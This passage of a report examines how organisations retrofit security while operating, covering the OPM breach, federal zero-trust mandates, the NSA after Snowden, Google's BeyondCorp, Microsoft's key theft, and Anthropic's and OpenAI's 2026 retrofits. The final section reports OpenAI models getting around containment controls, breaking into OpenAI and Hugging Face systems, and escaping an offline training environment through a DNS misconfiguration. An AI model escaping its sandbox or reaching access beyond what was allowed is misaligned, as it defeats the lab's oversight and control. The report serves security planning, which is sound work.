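House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Earliest known intrusion |
| March 2014 | An outside party alerts OPM, which begins to watch an intruder; documents describing OPM's systems are among the losses |
| May 7, 2014 | An attacker gets a separate foothold with a contractor's login |
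| May 27, 2014 | OPM expels the intruder it has been watching and misses the other foothold |
| July to August 2014 | Background investigation records leave the network |
| December 2014 | Personnel records of 4.2 million people leave through an Interior Department data center |
| March 2015 | Fingerprint data leaves |
| April 15, 2015 | OPM reports suspicious traffic to the government's computer emergency team |

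The hackers took 5.6 million fingerprints, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*. Victims cannot change their fingerprints the way they can change a stolen password.

Archuleta said that OPM's security upgrades had led to the discovery of the breach, and the record supports her. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) reports that OPM noticed the suspicious traffic with a decryption tool it had added in December 2014. A contract engineer in OPM's security operations center told House Oversight Committee staff that he was the first to detect it.

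But the tool arrived months after the attackers had stolen the background records, and in the same month that they stole the personnel records. OPM had also logged so little activity that nobody will ever know for certain everything they took, according to a House report quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A lab that improves its monitoring should likewise expect to discover old intrusions, and should start keeping logs long before it finishes the rest of its retrofit.

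According to Krebs on Security (2016), the House report by the committee's Republican staff found that requiring a second form of login earlier would have cut off the intruder. This is plausible because the May 2014 foothold relied on a stolen login, though an attacker who had already planted other ways in might have kept some access.

### Could the old systems carry encryption?

After the breach, lawmakers asked why OPM had left the records unencrypted. Donna Seymour, its technology chief, replied that some old systems might not support encryption. Some of the files were more than 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hacked federal files couldn’t be encrypted because government computers are too old* (2015). An expert quoted in the Federal Times article *OPM breach a failure on encryption, detection* (2015) thought that encryption could generally be added to old systems,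 though it might be very expensive.

Later events support the expert's view. Federal News Network reports that OPM began a vigorous effort to encrypt its databases in 2016 and, by a hearing the following February, had only one major database left to encrypt, which it planned to finish that year. So for most of the important databases, the obstacle seems to have been time and money.

Encryption might not have protected the records anyway. Archuleta said security experts had told her that the attackers had stolen privileged users' logins and could have decrypted the data. Although she was defending herself against heavy criticism, her argument is sound. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against an attacker who has logged in as an administrator. A lab that encrypts its stored model weights has the same problem, since authorized programs have to decrypt them.

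### OPM's attempt to move everything at once

OPM's larger plan was to abandon its old network. In June 2014, it hired the contractor Imperatis for a project that included a new environment called the Shell, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). OPM would build two modern data centers, renovate its old applications and move them in. In *U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018), OPM's Office of the Inspector General recalled that it had generally agreed with this strategy, but it distrusted the planning.

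Patrick McFarland, the inspector general, was worried enough about the project to issue a warning, *Flash Audit Alert* (McFarland, 2015), in June 2015 without waiting for a full audit. PBS quotes his view that the project's management was "entirely inadequate" and created a very high risk of failure. Many critical applications ran on aging mainframes and would need complete renovation before they could move. An earlier migration of a single system had taken two years and cost $30 million. Moving all 47 major systems at that price would cost about $1.4 billion, although that one system may not have been typical. OPM had directed nearly $70 million to new security controls over two years.

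The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) paused the security authorization of its systems while it modernized its IT infrastructure. Michael Esser, its assistant inspector general for audits, objected that the old systems would be in use for a long time and still needed to be assessed. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal year 2015 found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization, about twice as many as the year before. OPM still had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices.

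In May 2016, Imperatis told the government it was in financial distress, and its employees didn't come to work the next Monday, Nextgov's *OPM* (2016) reports. OPM said the departure would not affect operations. But it soon scrapped the modernization project, so systems whose authorizations had been extended stayed in the old environment, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. OPM ran an "authorization sprint" in fiscal year 2016 to catch up. The auditors saw progress but in 2017 still considered authorization a material weakness, their most serious rating.

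By fiscal year 2024, auditors rated the Office of Personnel Management's security at level 3 on the government's five-level scale, MeriTalk reports. That is a clear improvement on 2014, but it took a decade and is still one level short of what the government normally counts as effective.

### Thirty days of better logins

In June 2015, Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, gave agencies 30 days to fix some of their most urgent weaknesses. The White House's *FACT SHEET* describes an order to adopt multifactor login faster, especially for privileged users, whose access lets them change or control systems. Agencies also had to scan for signs of attackers, patch critical vulnerabilities and reduce the number of privileged users.

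Login security improved quickly. The share of civilian agencies' users with strong authentication rose from 42% to 72%, and among privileged users it rose from 33% to nearly 75%, according to Federal News Network's *In Focus*. An earlier effort that began in 2011 had reached only 42% by 2014. Most federal employees already carried a suitable smart card under a 2004 directive, so in many places agencies mainly had to require employees to use it.

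Fourteen agencies met the login target and ten did not. JD Supra's *White House Cyber Sprint Results Are In* points out that the government's report on the sprint gave no results for scanning, patching or reducing privileged access. The agencies may have made progress on these too, but the report covered only logins, the easiest goal to count. Even the login figures can overstate security, as OPM's experience shows, because a user may need a card to enter the network but only a password to open the applications inside it.

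### From device lists to zero trust

Finding out what was on a network took much longer. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security began the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which gives agencies tools to find the devices and software on their networks. In 2020, GAO examined three agencies that used the tools. Their officials said they could see their networks better, but none of the agencies had met all the program's key requirements. The tools could not count hardware accurately, partly because contractors had not always given each device a unique identifier.

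Congress tried to solve the funding problem with the Modernizing Government Technology Act of 2017. The act let agencies set up funds for replacing old systems and created a central Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress first gave $175 million and then another $1 billion in 2021. By April 2025, the fund's board had approved 69 projects at 34 agencies, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). One is OPM's move to zero trust, a design in which the system checks the identity, device and authorization behind every request, including requests from inside the network.

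The two appropriations total about 1.4% of what large agencies planned to spend on running and maintaining their systems in fiscal year 2025 alone. In December 2023, GAO found that 24 of the projects expected to save $756 million in total but had so far saved only $14.8 million. These savings figures don't measure security benefits, but they weaken the case that modernization will quickly pay for itself.

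President Biden made zero trust a government-wide goal in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. A few months earlier, investigators had found that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. The order required agencies to plan for zero trust and to adopt multifactor login and encryption within 180 days.

In January 2022, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-22-09, that set specific security goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. Agencies had to use phishing-resistant login methods, keep a complete inventory of their devices and encrypt traffic inside their own networks. They also had to enforce multifactor login at each application instead of only at the edge of the network. In 2014, none of 47 applications at OPM would have met that last requirement.

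Some old systems could not meet the deadline. In July 2025, GAO reported on the 11 federal systems it considered most in need of modernization. Eight could not adopt zero trust without being modernized, and one agency said that its system did not support multifactor login or advanced encryption. GAO had used the inability to adopt zero trust as one criterion for choosing the 11, so this proportion does not represent the government as a whole. The White House had foreseen the difficulty in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which called for a plan to remove within a decade the systems that could not adopt zero trust, or to reduce the risk from those that had to stay.

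The Defense Department has set itself a deadline of the end of September 2027 to complete the 91 activities that make up what it calls the target level of zero trust. One of the 11 systems on GAO's list is a 60-year-old system the department uses to manage its contracts, and in 2025 the department had no plan to modernize it.

### Systems that outlived their deadlines

For fiscal year 2025, the 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems. The federal share in fiscal year 2015 was about 75%, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016). These percentages include the upkeep of modern systems, and nobody knows how much goes to old ones because the budget office does not require agencies to identify them. But the figures show no shift in spending from upkeep to replacement.

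GAO had drawn up an earlier list of ten critical systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them, including one at OPM that took until September 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services had a system that was already 50 years old in 2019, and it expected to finish modernizing it in 2035. Homeland Security had no completion date for its system. On another list of 65 old systems, agencies had finished modernizing 28 and had not yet started on three.

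The 11 systems on the newer list were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. Seven had known security flaws that could not be fixed without modernizing the systems. Replacing the hardware does not solve this problem, because the old code can run on new machines. The Treasury had kept replacing the computers for its 59-year-old tax-processing system, so its oldest hardware was one year old, but it still ran the old code.

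Replacement can also fail repeatedly. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernize its health records after 2001 and is now on its fourth. At the Federal Aviation Administration, new air traffic control systems can take more than 12 years on average to complete, partly because the agency has not always divided the work into manageable pieces.

When a system cannot be retired, its owner can sometimes isolate it. One agency told GAO that it kept a system off both the internet and the department's network because some of its components could not receive updates. Isolation is a cheap and sensible protection for a system that works alone, but it is impractical for one that has to exchange data all day.

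Recent audits of whole agencies are mixed.

- The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2026) found weaknesses in four of ten security areas at the FBI, and vulnerabilities related to three recommendations from earlier audits.
- The Small Business Administration earned the top rating for incident response in fiscal year 2025 but only level 2 in six other areas, including asset management and control of access, according to FedScoop.
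- At Veterans Affairs, auditors found continuing deficiencies, but the department said they had not fully reflected its progress, MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports.

Security can also get worse again. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell from level 4 to level 2 in one year, according to American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective:' OIG says*. Its chief risk officer and others in the same office had left in March 2025, and the bureau had not replaced them. It was also using software that vendors no longer updated.

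### The NSA after Snowden

OPM was a personnel agency with a weak security staff. The National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so few organizations know more about network security. The NSA also had a strong motive to improve after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

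In June 2013, the NSA began a program called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures against insiders. The agency's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress then required the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General to check. Its auditors visited four sites and examined seven measures that they considered especially important for the report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

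| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Effective |
| Count the administrators | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial: server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partial: some high-risk users did not have it |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective: the technology did not cover all of them |
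| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective: the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective: the number rose |

The last two failures began with missing records. Before the program, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials said they had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency removed privileged access from some users and made them reapply for it. This gave the NSA its first reliable count, which it should have used as the starting point for cuts. Instead, it reported the result as a reduction, and the number then kept growing.

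The NSA's list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's theft. In early 2014, the agency made everyone who wanted this permission apply for it. Fewer people applied than the agency had guessed were on the old list, so it declared the measure complete. As a hypothetical example, if an agency guesses that 1,000 people have a permission and 700 apply for it, the agency can claim a 30% cut even if only 600 people had it before and the number has gone up.

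Auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed the lack of a strategy that included a way to measure success. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, after it had begun putting the measures in place. NSA officials answered that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that they had greatly improved security while carrying on a mission that changed daily. The auditors accepted that the situation had been fluid but kept their findings.

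The NSA's defense has some merit, because spending a year on a plan while every administrator kept the same access as Snowden would have been reckless. The auditors also chose measures they thought posed a higher risk, so their results do not show how well the NSA did on the other 33. But the audit is strong evidence that skill and motive are not enough to complete a retrofit, because the unfinished measures included basic ones such as locking server racks.

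In August 2016, two days before the date on the audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the NSA. He had taken classified material home over about 20 years. He took much of it before the new measures, so his case is weaker evidence against them than the audit is.

### Which obstacles a lab would share

The government changed its login rules in weeks because one rule at the network's entrance covers everyone who signs in there. A complete inventory takes much longer, since every office has to find its own equipment and new devices keep arriving. Old applications take the longest to secure, because engineers have to understand and rewrite each one while people still depend on it. A lab can probably expect to finish these tasks in the same order, but not in the same number of years.

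Much of the federal delay comes from conditions that labs don't face. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, while a migration can take many years. Purchasing law slows agencies down when they choose a contractor or replace one that quits. Federal technology projects have failed too often for decades, as GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) notes, so they are a poor guide to what a well-run company can do. A lab's oldest code is much younger than the Treasury's, and its engineers know the languages it is written in. For these reasons, the 12 years that air traffic systems can take don't predict how long a research cluster would take.

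In another way, the federal record makes the job look too easy. Most of the goals that agencies struggled with, such as using multifactor login and keeping a list of devices, are basic measures, and RAND's benchmark already includes multifactor login at SL1. An agency could meet every goal in M-22-09 and still fall far short of SL5.

Like OPM, a lab would find it hard to switch anything off. Its customers depend on its models, as retirees depended on OPM's payments, and stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time. Its research teams may also run their own tools, as OPM's offices ran their own systems, so a new security chief may be responsible for equipment that nobody has listed.

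OPM's halted authorizations are a warning for any lab that builds a new enclave beside its old cluster. Engineers will be tempted to stop repairing the old cluster because it is due to be replaced. If the new enclave is late, the lab's most valuable work may spend years on an unmaintained network. The lab can avoid this by giving the old cluster its own budget and security staff until the last protected model has been moved.

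Before a lab withdraws any access, it should save a dated count of everyone who has it, including those with indirect access through service accounts and shared software, so that it could repeat the count a year later, which the NSA could not do. Someone outside the team making the cuts should do the counting, because the NSA's own staff had marked both reductions as complete.

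## How Google and Microsoft rebuilt security while operating

Google and Microsoft had money and skilled engineers, and they didn't face the annual budgets and purchasing rules that slow federal agencies. After hackers linked to China broke in, they also had a strong reason to change. Even so, their retrofits took years and left important work unfinished.

### Google stops trusting its own network

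In December 2009, Google detected hackers from China who had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google disclosed the attack the following month in *A new approach to China* (2010) and said that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. The attack became known as Operation Aurora. Google believed that one of the hackers' main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed to do so.

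Before BeyondCorp, an employee in a Google office could reach internal services because Google trusted its office network. Employees elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that in effect put them inside that network. BeyondCorp instead checks the person and device behind every request. It was an early form of zero trust, the approach the US government later required of its own agencies.

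Google's accounts differ on why it adopted BeyondCorp. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, date the rethink to 2011 and give productivity as a reason alongside security. Staff increasingly worked outside the office and disliked the VPN, while many contractors in the office needed only a few services. Manfra and Snyder (2024), in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches*, credit the 2009 intrusion, but they were also offering government customers favorable prices to switch to Google's products. Both reasons may be true. If so, BeyondCorp made daily work easier for many of the people it affected, which most security retrofits do not.

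### Listing the devices and grading them

A system that grants access based on the device needs an accurate list of devices. Google (2019) reports that it audited its whole fleet before it introduced BeyondCorp. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes the inventory that Google's engineers then built, which combined more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day.

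Combining the records was difficult because they identified the same laptop in different ways. The purchasing records might list its serial number, the encryption records the serial number of its hard drive, and the network records the address of its network card. Repairs made this worse because technicians swapped parts between machines. A small share of mismatched records could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications.

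The system used this information to give each device a level of trust, and each service required a minimum level. Google (2019) began with four levels. More levels would have allowed finer rules but would have confused the people who applied them. To reach a high level, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security updates and consistent records across every source. A laptop missing a critical update might reach only the services that could repair it, and a laptop reported stolen could not reach any services.

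Google also had to decide what each employee needed to access. eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls* reports that Google reorganized its job categories around questions such as who needs to see source code.

### Finding out what would break

Google's engineers next put internal applications behind an access proxy, which checks each request before passing it to the application. This was easier because most of the applications ran in a web browser. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google built the proxy on the web servers that already handled traffic to its applications. Application teams could therefore add the new checks without writing their own.

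The engineers considered closing off the old privileged network one application at a time, but thought this would be hard to coordinate and likely to disrupt work. Instead, they built a restricted network in its final form and gradually moved devices to it. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, describe how they decided which devices were ready:

1. They recorded a sample of the traffic passing through the company's routers and looked for uses that the new rules would block.
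2. They put a simulator on employees' computers. It applied the restricted network's rules to real traffic and logged what would have failed, but let the traffic through.
3. They fixed or replaced the applications that appeared in the logs.
4. When a computer's traffic complied with the rules, an automated process moved it to the restricted network.

The simulator could also block the forbidden traffic on a single computer, so an employee could try the new rules and quickly undo them if something failed. During the migration, engineers found services still running that everyone thought had been switched off.

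Fixing a few widely used services can let many computers move to the new rules at once. If each computer depends on 20 services, and each service has an independent 5% chance of failing under the new rules, only about 36% of computers could move without trouble. If repairs cut that chance to 1%, about 82% could. After Google had put the web applications behind the proxy and started running the automated process, more than half of all its devices moved within a year.

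New computers still joined the old network by default, and people who had not moved could keep creating applications that depended on it. Google therefore reversed the default, site by site, moving everyone who did not have an exception.

The migration caused little disruption by Google's own measure. BeyondCorp initially accounted for 0.8% of the problems technical support handled, and later for 0.3%. These figures are useful evidence about inconvenience, but they don't show whether attackers found it harder to get in.

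Half the fleet moved in one year, after long preparation. Peck and colleagues say it took years to identify every device as it joined the network, and several more before trust levels could determine which network each device joined.

### The last 20%

The remaining applications took a disproportionate amount of work. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that could not prove which device they ran on, or that communicated in older ways. Some needed more speed than a distant proxy could provide. Many supported critical work such as finance and physical security.

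In 2016, Osborn and colleagues wrote that every exception had an owner and an expiry date enforced by software. The 2023 account suggests that Google did not keep this up. Full-time employees could grant themselves exceptions by choosing from a list of known problems. Openings in the restricted network for printers and emergency chat lasted much longer than planned. Gonçalves and colleagues now advise that exceptions at least expire unless someone renews them.

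After the early success, management support faded and the remaining work was underfunded. Google also switched off the analysis that had shown which applications people were using. The number of people with exceptions grew, and the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about those people's needs.

The pandemic unexpectedly helped, because the privileged network existed only in offices and people working from home needed another route. Many went back to the VPN, and Google withdrew their privileged access on the condition that they kept using the VPN when they returned to the office. The VPN still relied partly on trust in the network, but its rules were narrower and each permitted use had a known owner.

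Google eventually formed a team of security engineers, support staff and managers to handle the remainder. The team announced deadlines months ahead and let employees temporarily postpone a move if they explained what they needed the old access for. These explanations gave the team back some of the information it had lost.

Google began BeyondCorp in 2010, according to Saltonstall (2017) in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. In June 2023, it was still moving the last VPN users to better solutions. Google's guide to zero trust calls the project a "decade-long journey".

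BeyondCorp also did not stop Linwei Ding from taking files about Google's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023. It checks the person and the device, which does little against an employee with legitimate access and a company laptop.

### Only reviewed code may touch user data

An engineer could also reach sensitive data by writing a program that runs in Google's data centers. Google controls this with Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. According to Google (2019), a colleague must review and approve a code change before it enters the central repository. Google's build system then turns the code into a program inside a sealed environment and attaches a record of where it came from. Borg's checker rejects a program that lacks a proper record or breaks the rules for that job (Google, 2019).

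The record matters because a review does not help if an engineer can run a different program from the one the colleague approved. In the invented lab, 230 of the 241 people who could reach the weights could do so by submitting jobs or changing the software that jobs start from. Under a rule like Google's, none of those 230 could reach the weights that way without a colleague's approval. The rule has the usual weaknesses of two-person approval, and it would also fail if a thief controlled the build system.

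Google Cloud says that Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs, but that its fairly uniform production systems make it easier to control access to user data. A research cluster is far less uniform, so the rule would suit a lab's finished models better than its experiments, as would signed code in an enclave.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft acted much more abruptly in 2002. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through its software the year before, and in January Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The next month, the company halted Windows development while about 8,500 engineers took security training and reviewed the existing code. Gates later said that Microsoft had expected the halt to last 30 days, but that it lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

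That comes to roughly $12,000 per engineer, and Microsoft got a measurable improvement for it. The company later counted 62 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, the first server version to benefit from the halt, over comparable periods after release. Microsoft's own counts cover only flaws that somebody found. The review also missed a flaw that Windows Server 2003 shared with older versions, and the Blaster worm exploited it in August 2003. In 2004, Microsoft made security reviews a permanent part of developing most of its products.

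### A key that should have been retired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. According to the report, Google's analysts had found a link between the group behind Operation Aurora and at least one entity tied to the hackers.

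The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's login system used to create tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could make tokens for other people's accounts. The theft worked because of several separate pieces of security debt:

- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but put this off.
- It had automated the replacement of keys for business accounts, but still replaced those for consumer accounts by hand.
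- It stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether in 2021, after the manual process was linked to a major outage.
- It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.
- It had combined the lists of consumer and business keys for customers' convenience, without properly updating the software that told them apart. As a result, a consumer key could open business email.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft when it noticed unusual activity in a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft revoked the key within two weeks of the warning but could not tell the Board how the hackers had obtained it, even after investigating 46 theories.

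The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. The hackers probably already controlled his device when Microsoft gave him a login. Microsoft suspects this intrusion led to the key's theft but has produced no specific evidence. A firm that buys another company can unknowingly take on its security debt.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other major cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The Board suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

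### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. That September, Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the program, and that both of the company's login systems now replaced their signing keys automatically and kept them in dedicated hardware. These changes fixed two of the weaknesses behind the 2023 theft.

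In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential computing, and that one hardened set of software checked about 90% of the login tokens for Microsoft's own applications. After 17 months, Microsoft had nearly completed five of the program's 28 objectives and made significant progress on another 11, with the remaining 12 further behind.

These are all Microsoft's figures, and outside checks are scarce. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits the company with significant effort to remove technical debt. As a Board member he had unusual access, but he was giving his impression, not audit results. The Board could not follow up, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025. That July, hackers, including groups linked to China, broke into organizations that ran their own copies of Microsoft's SharePoint software,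 after the company's first fix for the flaws proved incomplete.

### Why the debt came back

The 2002 reform dealt mainly with how engineers write software that customers install, whereas the 2023 failure was mainly in how Microsoft ran an online service. A programmer can review every line of a login system without considering who will replace its keys in five years. Microsoft had designed its consumer login system more than 20 years before the Board reported, and kept using it as the company's business moved to the cloud.

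Some of the debt also dated from well after 2002, including the combined list of keys, the newly bought company and the decision to stop replacing keys. That decision is easy to understand, because customers complain immediately about an outage, while nobody notices an old key until someone steals it. The managers who stopped the manual process may have been right that it was unsafe, but they should then have set a deadline for the automatic one.

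Google's leaders also lost interest once the most visible work was done, and the number of exceptions grew, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Microsoft. A retrofit can remove old security debt, but a company needs a permanent budget and regular checks to keep new debt from replacing it.

| | Google's BeyondCorp | Microsoft in 2002 | Microsoft from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intrusion in 2009; more work outside the office | Worms in 2001 | Theft of a signing key |
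| People assigned | Not published | About 8,500 | Equivalent of 34,000 full time |
| What stopped | No general halt reported | Windows development, for nearly two months | No general halt reported |
| First results | Several years for most of the basics | Windows Server 2003, after about 14 months | Automatic key replacement, after about 10 months |
| Completion | Unfinished after 13 years | Reviews became permanent in 2004 | Unfinished in April 2025 |
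| Left undone | Some uses of the VPN | Flaws in existing code; the running of online services | 12 of 28 objectives without significant progress |

The projects differed too much for the table to show which method works best. Halting development suited the review of code that 8,500 people were writing, but it would not have produced Google's device inventory in two months. The staffing figures also can't be compared, because the 2023 figure covers work across a whole company.

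Both companies also survived and chose most of what to publish. A firm that abandoned a similar project would be unlikely to write about it. Google began selling parts of BeyondCorp in 2017, so it had a commercial reason to describe a successful migration, although its 2023 paper openly describes what went wrong. Microsoft looks worse partly because a government panel examined its failure in detail. Google told the panel about its own 2009 intrusion, including details it had never made public, but no comparable public report covers what Google did afterward.

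### How a frontier lab's task differs

A lab has fewer old systems than either company had. Osborn and colleagues found that phones were easier to bring into BeyondCorp than other devices because phones used few old communication methods. A young lab's office software probably has the same advantage.

A lab also replaces its infrastructure faster. When it opens a new cluster, it can apply strict rules there from the first day, much as Google built its restricted network beside the old one. However, a team in a hurry may copy the old cluster's settings, including all the exceptions.

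The research itself is likely to be harder to move. Google struggled with, among other things, shared file storage and programs that could not tolerate a slow connection, and a training cluster depends heavily on both. These cases were exceptions at Google but may be central to a lab's work. BeyondCorp also covered only employees' access to internal services, so it did not address how thousands of accelerators exchange data during training.

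The simulator is probably the easiest part to copy. A lab could test its existing training jobs against the rules of a planned enclave for several months, logging every connection the rules would block but letting it through. The log would give the lab a list of dependencies, which open research clusters usually lack. The lab should keep logging after most jobs have moved, because it will understand the remaining jobs least.

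## How OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt security in 2026 while still training models

OpenAI and Anthropic both carried out large security retrofits in 2026 and kept training models for most of that time. Their systems are younger than Google's or Microsoft's, but the companies faced a new threat from their own models, which had become good enough at hacking to break out of the networks that held them. Nearly everything known about the two retrofits comes from the companies themselves.

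### Anthropic's standard for non-state thieves

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The earlier standard, ASL-2, covered opportunistic attempts to steal weights. ASL-3 aims to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the group that RAND's SL3 covers.

Anthropic adopted the new ASL-3 standard for Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. It did so to develop and test the controls before it needed them, and it reserved the right to relax them if the model turned out to be less capable.

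The security part had more than 100 controls. For example, two people had to authorize access to weights, and engineers had to follow stricter procedures when they changed a system. Anthropic also put a preliminary limit on outbound bandwidth from the systems that held weights, so that security software could block traffic when an unusual amount of data was leaving. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that even a thief who controlled much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limit also helped because Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

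Anthropic's full report on the ASL-3 activation describes the security measures as protection against non-state actors, and the company listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on. A lab could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and have no good reason to think it could stop a foreign intelligence service, the kind of attacker that worries governments most.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the broader goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models. Limiting outbound data helps only against theft. Anthropic expects many of the roadmap's goals to need work from the whole company.

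### OpenAI stops its models and readmits them one job at a time

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

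According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a narrower, safer way to execute code. Engineers then reviewed each workload (a separate training, testing or research job) to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

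Google had used its simulator to find out what would break before it blocked anything. Blocking first, as OpenAI did, reveals hidden dependencies faster because a job that needs a blocked connection fails at once, but research stops in the meantime. The delay also grows with the number of jobs. If a lab has 1,000 jobs and 20 engineers who each clear one a day, the last job restarts after ten working weeks. OpenAI could hardly have left its models running while it simulated new rules, since they had already broken out.

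Over the following weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of any job that ran code written by a model. It set up its network controls so that a single compromised job or service should not be able to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. Shared services are convenient because many jobs can use them, but a flaw in one can connect jobs that the lab meant to keep apart.

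OpenAI had a second reason to hurry. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stops frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet from research clusters; begins to readmit jobs |
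| August 7 | Pauses internal work that falls short of the stricter rules |
| August 18 | Reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 26 | Says that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| September 20 | A model in training reaches the internet; OpenAI pauses frontier training again |
| October 1 | Resumes frontier training |
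| November 18 | Describes frontier training with no live internet access |

OpenAI's August pause was only partial, because smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) reported. But a significant number of Astra workloads were still stopped on August 18, and OpenAI said they would stay stopped until it had moved them to environments that met the new requirements. It moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because it needed the results to decide whether larger runs could restart.

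Some of the security debt was in how people handled warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw a model reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how much the earlier events mattered. Labs can change how they handle warnings without moving any workloads, and OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

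### A gap in the offline world

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. Models could still practice browsing, searching and using applications in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large stored copy of web pages. On September 20, a model in training found a way out through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI said it then paused frontier training to strengthen its containment, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full.

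Engineers tend to leave a DNS service connected when they isolate a network, because so many programs need it. OpenAI also kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication after July. During the retrofit, it had AI agents attack its own training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that nearly all of the remaining connections had flaws that gave the agents partial internet access.

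The earlier example of a lab with 100 exceptions assumed each had a 1% chance of giving a thief a usable route. OpenAI's result suggests that 1% may be far too low when the attacker is a capable AI model. But limited internet access is not the same as a route for stealing weights, and OpenAI said its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

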